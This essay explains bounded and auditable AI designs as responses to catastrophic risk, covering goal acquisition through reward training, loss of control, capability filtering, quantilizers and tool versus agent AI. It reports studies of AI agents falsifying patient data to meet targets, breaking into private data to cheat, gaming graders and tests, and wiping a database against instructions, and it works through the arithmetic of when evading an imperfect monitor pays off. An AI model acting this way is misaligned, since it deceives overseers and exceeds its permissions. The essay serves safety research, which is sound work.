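# Bounded and auditable designs for advanced AI as a response to catastrophic risk

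## The risk and the idea of limiting it by design

Bounded and auditable AI designs are meant to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Proposals for such designs focus on what kind of system to build, whereas much AI safety work takes a powerful general system as given and tries to make it behave well, first by training and then by testing. Some proposals would restrict the tasks a system can do or the actions it can take. Others call for building systems without goals, proving mathematical limits on a system's effects, or making its inner workings readable enough for an outsider to check.

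Catastrophic risk here means the chance of very large, hard-to-reverse harm, mainly from AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. People can also do great harm by misusing a perfectly obedient system. Some of the designs would help with misuse too, but it is a side issue in most of this literature.

### How a system acquires goals that nobody specified

Companies build today's general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, in two stages. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, described both in a September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate what people have written, along with related images and video, and gains most of its knowledge of the world. The second stage is reinforcement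 learning, or training by trial and error. A scoring process judges what the model does, and small adjustments to the network make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Developers use reinforcement learning for three purposes. The first is to train a model to write out private reasoning before it answers, using problems whose answers a computer can check. The second is to train it to complete tasks by using software tools and dealing with people. The third, called alignment training, is to reward behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of.

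An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on the world, and the second stage makes a model more like one. According to Bengio, there are several ways a model acquires goals that nobody specified. The model imitates text written by people pursuing goals, so it picks up their goals along with the patterns in the text. Raters' approval is a vague target, and a model can win it by flattering the raters or withholding information from them. Rewards adjust the network only during training, but the finished system continues to act as if it were still being rewarded.

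Some goals are instrumental, meaning they are useful as steps towards other goals. Staying in operation, learning about the surroundings and gaining control over them would help with almost any task, so a system that searches well for ways to finish its task may arrive at these goals without anyone giving them to it. The reasoning is weaker for small, quickly finished tasks. An agent booking a restaurant table, for example, gains little from taking control of more computers. Bengio uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand, as one might say a plant seeks sunlight, and the account doesn't depend on machines having experiences.

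*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes a test in which an agent running on the model Qwen3.6-27B managed hospital data and had a target for patient satisfaction. When its instructions required it to meet the target, the agent reported that the hospital had missed it. But when the instructions only attached an incentive to the target, the agent rewrote the patient file several times without being told to falsify anything, raising the lowest scores from 80–84 to 90–93.

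Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, traces such behaviour to incentives. The paper starts from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test broke into another company's private data to cheat, as Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*. Baum considers an agent that earns reward for finishing its mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent finishes 60% of missions when it keeps the rules and 90% when it breaks them, that it earns 1 point for a finished mission, and that it loses 2 points when caught. Breaking the rules then earns more on average whenever the monitor catches fewer than 15% of violations, because at 15% the average is 0.9 − (2 × 0.15) = 0.6, the same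 as for keeping the rules. A penalty of 10 points would lower that threshold to 3% but not remove it. The agent can also gain by getting better at evading the monitor, so more training can make a system less safe.

There is some direct measurement as well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took two copies of one model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described automatic graders that reward coding style A, while the company's leadership prefers style B. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure is a simple difference:

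grader gap = (share of outputs in style A when the grader favours A and leadership favours B) − (share of outputs in style A when the grader favours B and leadership favours A)

For example, if the first copy writes in style A 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The team applied this measure to successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap grew as reinforcement learning continued, while the corresponding gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed fairly flat and close to zero. In a late snapshot, what the model had learned about the grader's preferences heavily influenced even whether it kept a promise to its supervisor.

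That is good evidence that reward training can produce an unintended disposition. It is weaker evidence about finished products, which do go through safety training. The measure also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

It is harder to tell how deep such goals go. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of the seven models tended to cheat to pass the test, in 88% of episodes overall. When the experimenters added one sentence stating whether the test or the specification took priority, cheating fell to zero in 280 episodes. In 279 of those, the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The cheating therefore looks more like a bad guess about an ambiguous instruction than a hidden goal. However, a clarifying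 sentence only helps with conflicts that someone anticipated.

Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, rejects talk of rogue goals. On this view, language models are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story the context has started and cannot step back when a plan proves absurd. The break-in at Hugging Face was therefore, in Archer's account, a failure of general intelligence, and a truly general system would have questioned its instructions. The disagreement with Bengio matters most for how the problem will change as systems improve. It may shrink if greater capability leads systems to question bad plans, but it will grow if capability mainly makes them better at searching for ways to score, as Bengio and Baum expect. Neither side has settled this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) offers a way to measure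 which traits reinforcement learning makes more common, and notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion.

### Loss of control

An unintended goal becomes a catastrophic risk when people can't correct the system that has it. This is usually called loss of control, but official texts define it differently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, defines it more narrowly, as systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

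The Code's and the Report's definitions differ greatly in practice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding system that wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The Code's definition covers that case, but the Report's does not, because regaining control was simple. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the year's cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control, though under the Code's definition they would arguably already count as loss of control.

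To get past the dispute, Stix and colleagues sort cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The cost stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from the one US security agencies used in 2011 to mark a national-level event.
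- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The scale is based on few scenarios. The team found 40 scenarios of lost control in 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Those estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction. The team also used a single cost figure for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show a harm that is mild but very hard to stop. The scale is more useful for naming kinds of lost control than for measuring them. Catastrophic risk, as defined above, includes strict loss of control and the more severe cases of bounded loss of control.

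The *Playbook* calls harm "bounded" if people eventually contain it, however the system was built. In the rest of this discussion, "bounded" describes the system itself.

The way safety engineers think about control leads towards this second use. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) treat safety as keeping a system within stated constraints, and loss of control as the system operating outside them. They also cite a distinction between active loss, where the AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Either could end in catastrophe if the system ran a power grid or had a role in nuclear command. Stating the constraints and showing that the system will stay within them is a design problem. Limits on the system do less to keep people attentive, which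 is mostly not a design problem.

### What "bounded" and "auditable" mean

A bounded system is an AI system for which someone can show, before it runs, that its possible effects stay within stated limits. A long record of good behaviour isn't enough to show this, because possible effects include rare ones. A system is bounded only with respect to the limits stated, so the same program may have a firm limit on how much money it can spend and none on what it can persuade people to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a strict version of this definition, which requires a mathematical model covering every potential future effect that bears on the safety requirement, and a guarantee, relative to that model, that the system meets the requirement.

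An AI system is auditable if an outside examiner can check how it works or why it acts as it does. A company's own assurance isn't enough, and neither is the system's explanation of itself if nobody can test whether it is true. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to describe a proof certificate that others can verify. An examiner could confirm every line of such a certificate without knowing how the neural network inside the system reaches its decisions.

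The two properties are independent, and all four combinations exist:

| | Auditable | Hard to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | An old-fashioned chess program with hand-written rules for scoring positions | A neural network that reads chest X-rays and outputs one number, the probability of pneumonia |
| Not bounded | A rule-based trading program with no cap on its positions | A language-model agent with open internet access and broad permissions |

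The chess program can only output legal moves, and anyone with the code can trace why it ranked one move above another. The trading program's rules may be just as readable, but their effect on a market depends on how everyone else trades, so no one can determine that effect in advance by reading the code.

The X-ray reader shows why a bound alone may not satisfy anyone. Højmark and colleagues cite a real pneumonia classifier that gave correct answers by recognising which hospital took the image instead of signs of the disease. Its output never left the stated range. The bound also covers only what the network emits, not what a doctor does after reading it. The same gap exists in any system that only gives advice.

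### The argument in four premises

The case for limiting AI by design, put together from several authors, comes to this:

1. A capable agent may pursue goals that its developers did not intend.
2. Training and testing cannot rule this out.
3. Developers can establish some limits on a system in advance.
4. Systems within those limits are useful enough that people will build them.

Besides the evidence on reward training, Dalrymple and colleagues give two general reasons why an AI system may develop unintended goals. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want in open-ended situations, and a system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct description. They add that greater intelligence is a large advantage in any conflict of interests, so the same mistake matters more in a more capable system.

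Training may not rule such goals out because, as Baum points out, an agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. Højmark and colleagues observe that a well-aligned model and a reward-seeking one can look identical while a grader is watching. Examiners may also miss failures that are present in tests. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a 2026 conference talk, Bengio concludes that because the problem is unsolved, researchers should change what they build.

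That conclusion needs the other two premises. If nobody can rule out unintended goals, that would justify caution or a halt to development. It favours a different design only if the same limits are real and leave a system worth having. A computer that never outputs anything is perfectly bounded but useless. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that systems with guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with systems that have none. In 2024, this was a forecast about technology that mostly did not exist.

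The sections on tasks, actions and proofs cover whether developers can establish limits in advance and how much those limits reduce usefulness. Training predictors to have no goals is an attempt to make the first premise false for one kind of system. Readable internals would weaken the second premise, since an examiner who could check a system's reasons might be able to rule out a bad goal. The section on controllability is relevant to the third premise because it covers which limits would keep people in charge, and the red-teaming record provides evidence on whether limits hold under attack. Competition from developers who accept no limits is the hardest test of the fourth premise.

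## Limits on tasks and capabilities

The most direct way to bound an AI system is to build it without dangerous abilities. A pocket calculator, for example, can't persuade anyone of anything, however fast it runs. With more useful systems, it is much harder to identify which abilities to leave out, and harder still to leave them out without losing the ones people want.

### The zone between useful and catastrophic

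*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post by Mateusz from the research group Convergence Analysis, represents every AI system as a point in a space with one dimension for each capability. An upper threshold marks the region to avoid, where a system's combination of capabilities would let it have effects of unlimited size that nobody can interrupt. Systems above a lower threshold could deliver much of the benefit people hope to get from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Mateusz calls the space between the two thresholds the Goldilocks zone.

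Because the danger comes from combinations of abilities, no single ability has to be kept at a low level. Suppose a disaster required a high level of both biochemistry and persuasion, and no other abilities mattered. A system could then be superhuman at biochemistry as long as it stayed poor at persuasion. Systems in the safe zone would have uneven abilities like these, so people would need different systems for different kinds of work.

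The claim that systems inside the zone can provide the main benefits of superintelligence is a conjecture. Mateusz's open questions include whether the zone exists and, if so, its size, shape and stability.

People may also misjudge where a system sits, so Mateusz adds a second safeguard, which is that the system should be interruptible, meaning people can stop it before its effects become unacceptable. This works only if people can notice harm before it becomes unacceptable and then act in time.

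The two layers give a specification with four parts: how large the system's effects can get and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside its domain of work and outside it. A system counts as Bounded AI if the four parts together are enough to conclude that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. The limits should be tighter outside the domain, because people have less control over the wider world than over, say, a laboratory. This definition is looser than the strict one from Dalrymple and colleagues, since a system can qualify partly because people would be able to stop it.

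The specification covers the whole system, not just the model. A scaffold, the ordinary program code that decides when to call a model and what to do with its output, can add abilities the model lacks on its own, and monitoring can remove some.

### A drug-discovery assistant in four cells

One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches the literature for candidate drugs, then designs and runs experiments on them. It needs to understand research papers, use search tools, turn what it finds into a search through possible chemicals, and correct experiments that go wrong. It must not be good at modelling human psychology or social dynamics, and it must not have the computer engineering skills to copy itself elsewhere. The post lists safety measures for the assistant without sorting them into cells. Sorted, they come out roughly like this:

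| | Bounded | Interruptible |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain (the laboratory and its experiments) | The assistant tests drugs only in glassware or on organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues, and favours compounds similar to ones already tested | A person or a conventional program checks each experiment before it starts |
| Outside the domain (patients, the internet, everything else) | The assistant lacks the skills to manipulate people or to copy itself to other computers | Animal and human trials let people stop a harmful drug before it reaches the public |

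The check before each experiment is probably the firmest of these limits. It helps that the check comes first, because a reaction can wreck equipment before anyone can switch it off. Favouring familiar compounds is a weaker limit, because a small chemical change can make a drug toxic. It also steers the assistant away from the novel drugs that would make it most valuable.

The specification is less reliable outside the laboratory. Mateusz acknowledges that trials can miss harms that take years to appear or that affect only people unlike the participants. Withdrawing a drug also doesn't heal anyone it has already injured. The remaining cell depends entirely on the assistant lacking certain skills. Mateusz suggests that training for drug research need not include knowledge of politics or society. But an assistant that reads papers and browses the web needs a good command of language, and today's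 developers get that by training on a very wide range of human writing, much of it about how people think and what motivates them.

The list of forbidden skills also omits knowledge of what poisons people. Forbidding it would be impractical, since judging toxicity is a large part of finding drugs. A malicious user could misuse that knowledge, and the outside check on each experiment would be the only safeguard.

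Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage. Examples include medical research, self-driving cars, psychotherapy and software for life-critical systems. Mateusz rules out some domains altogether because people understand them too poorly to set limits. One of these is automated AI safety research, except for subtasks that people can reliably check.

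### Services with bounded tasks

An older proposal limits a system's tasks but not its knowledge. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". Instead of one general agent, many services would each deliver a bounded result using bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might translate documents and another might design computer chips. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could do anything a general agent could do, although no single service could.

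Instrumental goals are of little use in small, quickly finished tasks, and the argument for safety builds on this. Drexler ties instrumental goals to final goals that have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future, and a bounded service doesn't need such final goals, however intelligent it is.

Drexler and Mateusz disagree about how much a system with a narrow task should know. Good translation needs broad knowledge of the world, because the right word often depends on what the text is about. Drexler thinks this shows that a system can know a great deal and still do one narrow task safely. Mateusz would keep knowledge the task doesn't need out of the system where possible, in case it ever acts outside that task.

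Developments since 2019 support Mateusz's caution. Companies trained large general models and adapted them to different services instead of building a separate system for each, so the network that translates a contract can also write software and plan a project. Instructions and permissions confine such a product to its task, and if they fail, the model still has its wider abilities. A short task can also have a large effect, as happened when the coding system working on a bounded task wiped a company's live database.

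Drexler warns that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents or empower bad actors, and he doesn't present the services model as safe in itself. He also writes that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among services that are not individually agents.

### Limits on how hard a system optimises

Drexler also argues that optimising a system strongly for a task makes it safer, because the system then devotes fewer resources to anything else. That is plausible when the measure of success includes everything that matters, but strong optimisation can cause harm when the measure leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system whose only aim is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

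The announcement introduced the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, who presented it in 2016. A quantilizer looks for a good action without looking for the very best one. It works in four steps:

1. Start from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the trades a careful human trader might make.
2. Rank the actions by the imperfect measure of success.
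3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.01, this is the best 1%, counted by probability.
4. Choose at random from what is left, in proportion to the original probabilities.

The safety guarantee follows from the last two steps. Throwing away 99% of the distribution and scaling up the rest makes each surviving action at most 100 times as likely as before. Each possible harm therefore adds at most 100 times as much to the average. In general, as long as costs are never negative:

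expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

Suppose a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and anything else a cost of 0, and the trader's actions have an expected cost of 0.000001, or one chance in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001, or one chance in ten thousand. Designers can rely on this bound without specifying what counts as a cost, as long as they know that actions drawn from the trusted distribution rarely incur it.

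The guarantee is only as good as that knowledge, and it can become useless in several ways. If the trader's actions carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the bound would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway. The guarantee also becomes useless when the task calls for an extraordinary plan. Finding a plan that a human would come up with once in a billion tries requires a q of about one in a billion, which raises the bound to 1,000.

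Long tasks raise a similar problem. If the system quantilizes each step separately, the factors multiply, so three steps with q = 0.01 give a factor of a million and bring the bound in the example back to 1. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over them. Risk also adds up over repeated use, so 10,000 separate uses at a risk of 0.0001 each allow for one expected catastrophe.

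Human actions may be safe partly because few people take the same one at the same time. A trade that is harmless when one trader makes it could crash the market if a million copies of a program made it together, so the trusted distribution's cost has to reflect how people will use the system. Quantilizers therefore suit the modest set of tasks where a somewhat better than typical human effort is enough.

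### Removing capabilities by filtering training data

A quantilizer limits how a system uses its abilities but does not remove them. Researchers have also tried to prevent a model from gaining an ability by removing the relevant text from its training data. Most of this work concerns misuse, particularly of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. It is still the best experimental evidence on whether developers can choose a model's capabilities.

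In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and filtered the training data so that the models would lack knowledge related to biological threats. The filter first checked documents against a list of technical terms and kept any with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of documents. In the two-stage version, a small language model then judged the rest. The stricter version dropped everything the list had flagged, about 8% of the documents used in pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

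The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to threats but fairly harmless in itself. In the harder format, where a model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

More strikingly, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge in a finished model, typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the main rival safeguard.

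Several teams have since varied the subject and the method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, and cut individual tokens instead of whole documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, kept the sensitive text but made the model store what it learned from it in a separate part of the network, which they then erased. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own module, which a company could switch on for trusted users only. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, worked on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. "Unlearning" in the table means training a finished model to suppress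 what it knows.

| | Largest model (parameters) | Removed | Resistance to retraining | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to threats | Up to 10,000 steps | None found on unrelated subjects |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Up to 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning | Slight loss in biology |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens, against 13 million after unlearning | Learning of other subjects 6% less efficient |
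| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp | About the same as filtering, in a small test | Small loss on general text |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Less than $80 of computing restored performance | Almost none on other proteins |

Filtering seems to work better as models grow, which is encouraging. In their largest model, Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens reduced medical ability to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computation. Removing whole documents reduced it only to that of a model trained with about 1/30 as much. Roland's team also saw the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widen with size. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more facts specific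 to a subject, which a filtered model can't pick up. These models are all far smaller than the leading commercial ones, though, so it is a guess that the trend continues.

How long filtering keeps a model ignorant depends on who has the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse even the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that the real obstacle is getting the text, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle disappears for protein sequences, which are mostly public. Filtering therefore looks like a decent barrier only where the removed material is rare.

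Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien's team gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model used it well. An agent with a search engine could therefore recover much of what the filter removed. The team notes that a person with the same search engine could also find this information, and that a company could take advantage of the model's ability to use such information by giving only trusted customers access to a sensitive database.

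Filters discard some harmless text and miss some hazardous documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, 56% of what it flags is harmless. Missed documents are worse for safety. When Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled, the filtered model handled the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model with 85% of the training. With separate modules the figure was 60%, because a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs much of the unlabelled text on its subject.

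A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. Some of Rathi and Radford's models gave fluent but false medical answers, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Training models to refuse can help, and the model with tokens removed from its training data learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as the unfiltered one.

Developers have to make these choices before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control (2026)* describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that had already learned it. Most of the knowledge stayed where it was, with a measure of what remained at 64.3% for the full method and 68.4% for a simpler one. Commercial filtering can be much less ambitious. The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual content,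 and leaves filters for individual harms to future versions. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit (2026)* points out that the same methods could also remove a model's knowledge of historical events or viewpoints that a government dislikes.

### Can dangerous and useful abilities be separated?

The filtering experiments show that developers can remove a body of facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this works because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents. Tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request don't depend on particular facts, and filtering has done much less to prevent them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* similarly concludes from the literature that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering seems to have a lasting effect, while filtering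 for toxicity or a very narrow scientific topic does not. It leaves open whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data.

Something like this already happens in image generators. *No Safe Dose (2026)* reports that models still produced unsafe pictures after training on a set with no unsafe images. The rate was 23.1% when the training set consisted of real photographs and other web images. Later training on only safe images raised the rate, possibly because it made the models more capable in general.

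This is a problem for Bounded AI. The skills on Mateusz's forbidden list are persuasion, social understanding and the ability to escape from a computer system. They matter most for loss of control, and they look more like general competence than specialist knowledge such as virology. None of the filtering experiments above tried to remove persuasion or the ability to escape. Roland and colleagues, whose results are among the most favourable, warn that clean separation may be impossible by any method when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap substantially.

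Mateusz relied on more than filtering. In early 2025, language models had strikingly uneven abilities, and some of the separation between abilities seemed to arise without deliberate effort. OpenAI's o1 could answer questions at the level of a doctoral student but couldn't play noughts and crosses properly. The company's Deep Research tool failed at adding four-digit numbers. Fitting a model into a real business took a lot of human work. Mateusz wondered how long this unevenness would last, and whether AI has a common core of intelligence like the one suggested by human ability tests. Conditions such as dyslexia and dyscalculia offered some hope, since they impair one ability and leave general intelligence intact.

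Some systems have naturally narrow abilities. Mateusz cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has been a great help to biologists. It has no means of deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown. Such models are good evidence that people can get large benefits without general competence, at least where the problem has a clean mathematical form and plenty of data. Narrow models can still be misused, however, which is why Maiwald's team studied protein models.

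Uneven abilities have proved an unreliable limit on general-purpose models. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* still described AI abilities in cyberattacks as uneven, and noted that most tests covered isolated skills rather than whole attacks. Within months Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published results for a new model called Mythos Preview. The test covered about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets, while two of the company's earlier models had reached at most level 3, once each.

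Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploiting known weaknesses. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to link separate steps into a complete attack.

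Anthropic did not set out to train these skills. The company says they emerged from general improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning. A developer relying on a safe zone could therefore improve a model only at ordinary programming, expect it to stay weak at attacks, and learn only from later tests that it had passed the upper threshold.

Software engineering is also where the overlap is easiest to see. Mateusz's specification for a coding agent requires skill at writing software and forbids the ability to plant weaknesses in it deliberately. But a programmer who can recognise and fix a memory error could also leave one in. Removing security research from the training data would take away some facts and techniques but leave the reasoning about code from which, according to Anthropic, the attacking skill grew. No one has run that experiment on a leading model, so this is an inference,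 but a filter that removed the attacking skill would probably also remove knowledge that a good programmer needs.

Removing hacking skills from AI would also harm defenders. The position paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack (2026)* argues that security now requires investment in offensive skill, because attackers will use AI whatever defenders do. It concedes that keeping such agents in responsible hands is a significant unsolved challenge.

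Anthropic released Mythos Preview only through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, and Cheng and colleagues give the model's jump in attacking ability as a primary reason. Restricting access may reduce misuse, but it leaves the system just as capable. Mateusz's safety measures for the coding agent likewise apply mostly to the system around the model. They include extensive tests, mathematical guarantees for high-risk software and a ban on the agent improving itself.

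According to Mateusz, such measures work only if the model is too weak in some respect to get around them. A drug-discovery assistant could conceivably meet this condition, since chemistry and computer security are different subjects. The condition is harder for a coding agent to meet, because its restrictions are made of software and the skill it would need to defeat them is close to the skill people want from it.

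## Limits on actions: advice-only systems and agents with fixed permissions

Even if developers can't remove a dangerous skill from a model, they can restrict what the model can do with it. The most restricted systems can only display text, and a person decides what to do about it. Less restricted agents can perform operations from a fixed list, such as creating a customer record. The least restricted agents have their own computers and open access to the internet. Designers can choose the set of permitted actions without understanding how the model works inside.

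### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for advice-only systems in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Tools versus agents*, Karnofsky described both kinds of system as first calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, based on a data set D. An agent then executes A. A tool AI instead summarises the calculation for a person, including A, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that score well on P.

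Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than people do but leaves the driving to them. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes him as saying that the software has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.

A tool's advantage over an agent is clearest when the calculation goes badly wrong. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would show both plans to people, who would reject the first.

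An oracle is also limited to answering questions, so from outside it can look just like a tool. But it may be a confined agent with goals of its own, which it can pursue only through its answers. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that oracles might be safer than unrestricted AI but remain potentially dangerous. Karnofsky had in mind a system with no agent to confine. Predictors trained to have no goals are a later attempt to build such a system.

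*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, lists several ways an oracle could cause trouble using only its answers. It could steer people towards easy, useless questions. It could also change the world to make it easier to predict. For example, an oracle rewarded for correctly forecasting bank failures could announce that a healthy bank was about to fail, causing a run that made the bank fail. As the system learns more about the world, its notion of "staying inside the box" could also change into something its designers never intended.

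Designers can shrink the set of possible answers further. An oracle that gives 20 yes-or-no answers can send only 2^20, or about a million, different messages. That is enough to pick a drug from a catalogue but not to write a computer program or a persuasive letter. This limit doesn't restrict what people do with an answer, so a single "yes" can still do enormous harm if the question is whether an incoming missile is real.

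### Why tools tend to become agents

Karnofsky also predicted that general intelligence could take the form of a tool, and wrote that this "ought to be our default picture" of how it would work. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* presents this alongside a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, and summarises two of Yudkowsky's points: building a tool AI isn't trivial, and it isn't obviously how people should or will develop general AI.

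An advice-only system isn't trivial to design, partly because it has to select what to display. A route planner can show nearly everything a driver cares about, such as time, distance and tolls. A plan to eradicate a disease has countless consequences, and any readable summary must leave out almost all of them. To mention the right ones, the system needs a good grasp of what people value, which is much of the problem that limiting it to advice was supposed to avoid.

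Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents even if people manage to build them, partly for economic reasons. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the system needs two seconds for each, and a person needs another 30 seconds to approve each one. An agent finishes in under seven minutes, while a tool takes about an hour and three quarters and needs a paid operator. Turning the tool into an agent may take only a few lines of code that execute whatever it recommends, so its owner has an easy way to speed things up.

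Gwern expects tools to be less intelligent than agents as well as slower, because agents can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. These choices are a kind of action, and a system that learns to make them well gets more out of its training than one that passively receives data.

Events have mostly supported Gwern's argument. The first popular chatbots were close to tools, and companies then trained their successors to operate software and sold them as agents. Reinforcement learning also improved the private reasoning that models do before answering, which improves their answers even when they only display text.

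The learning argument doesn't rule out advice-only systems. A developer could let a system act during training, on mathematics problems or in simulations, and later allow it only to give advice. However, reward training can instil unintended goals, so the resulting system might look like Karnofsky's tool but be closer to an oracle.

The economic argument is also stronger for some kinds of work than others. Having a radiologist sign off on a diagnosis is a small burden compared with the harm of a wrong one, and a company considering a merger can wait weeks for human review. When work involves thousands of small decisions, people have a strong incentive to stop checking them.

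### Advice too complex to judge

Suppose that, to reduce blackouts, a tool recommends new settings for 12,000 protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty lines on a power grid. An engineer who can properly review 60 relays a day would need 200 working days to check them all. The engineer could still miss a bad interaction, because there are about 72 million pairs of relays and a cascade can involve many more than two relays.

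The grid operator can reject the plan and lose the benefit, or approve it largely on trust. If the operator approves it, the tool has in effect chosen the action, even though a person still presses the button. The tool can then bring about any combination of settings that the operator would accept, not just display text.

The quality of the review can matter more than the tool's formal permissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 top-ranked plans has a serious hidden flaw and that the reviewer never rejects a sound plan. If the reviewer catches 90% of the flaws, about one in 1,000 accepted plans is flawed. If the plans are too complicated and the reviewer catches only 10%, about nine in 1,000 are.

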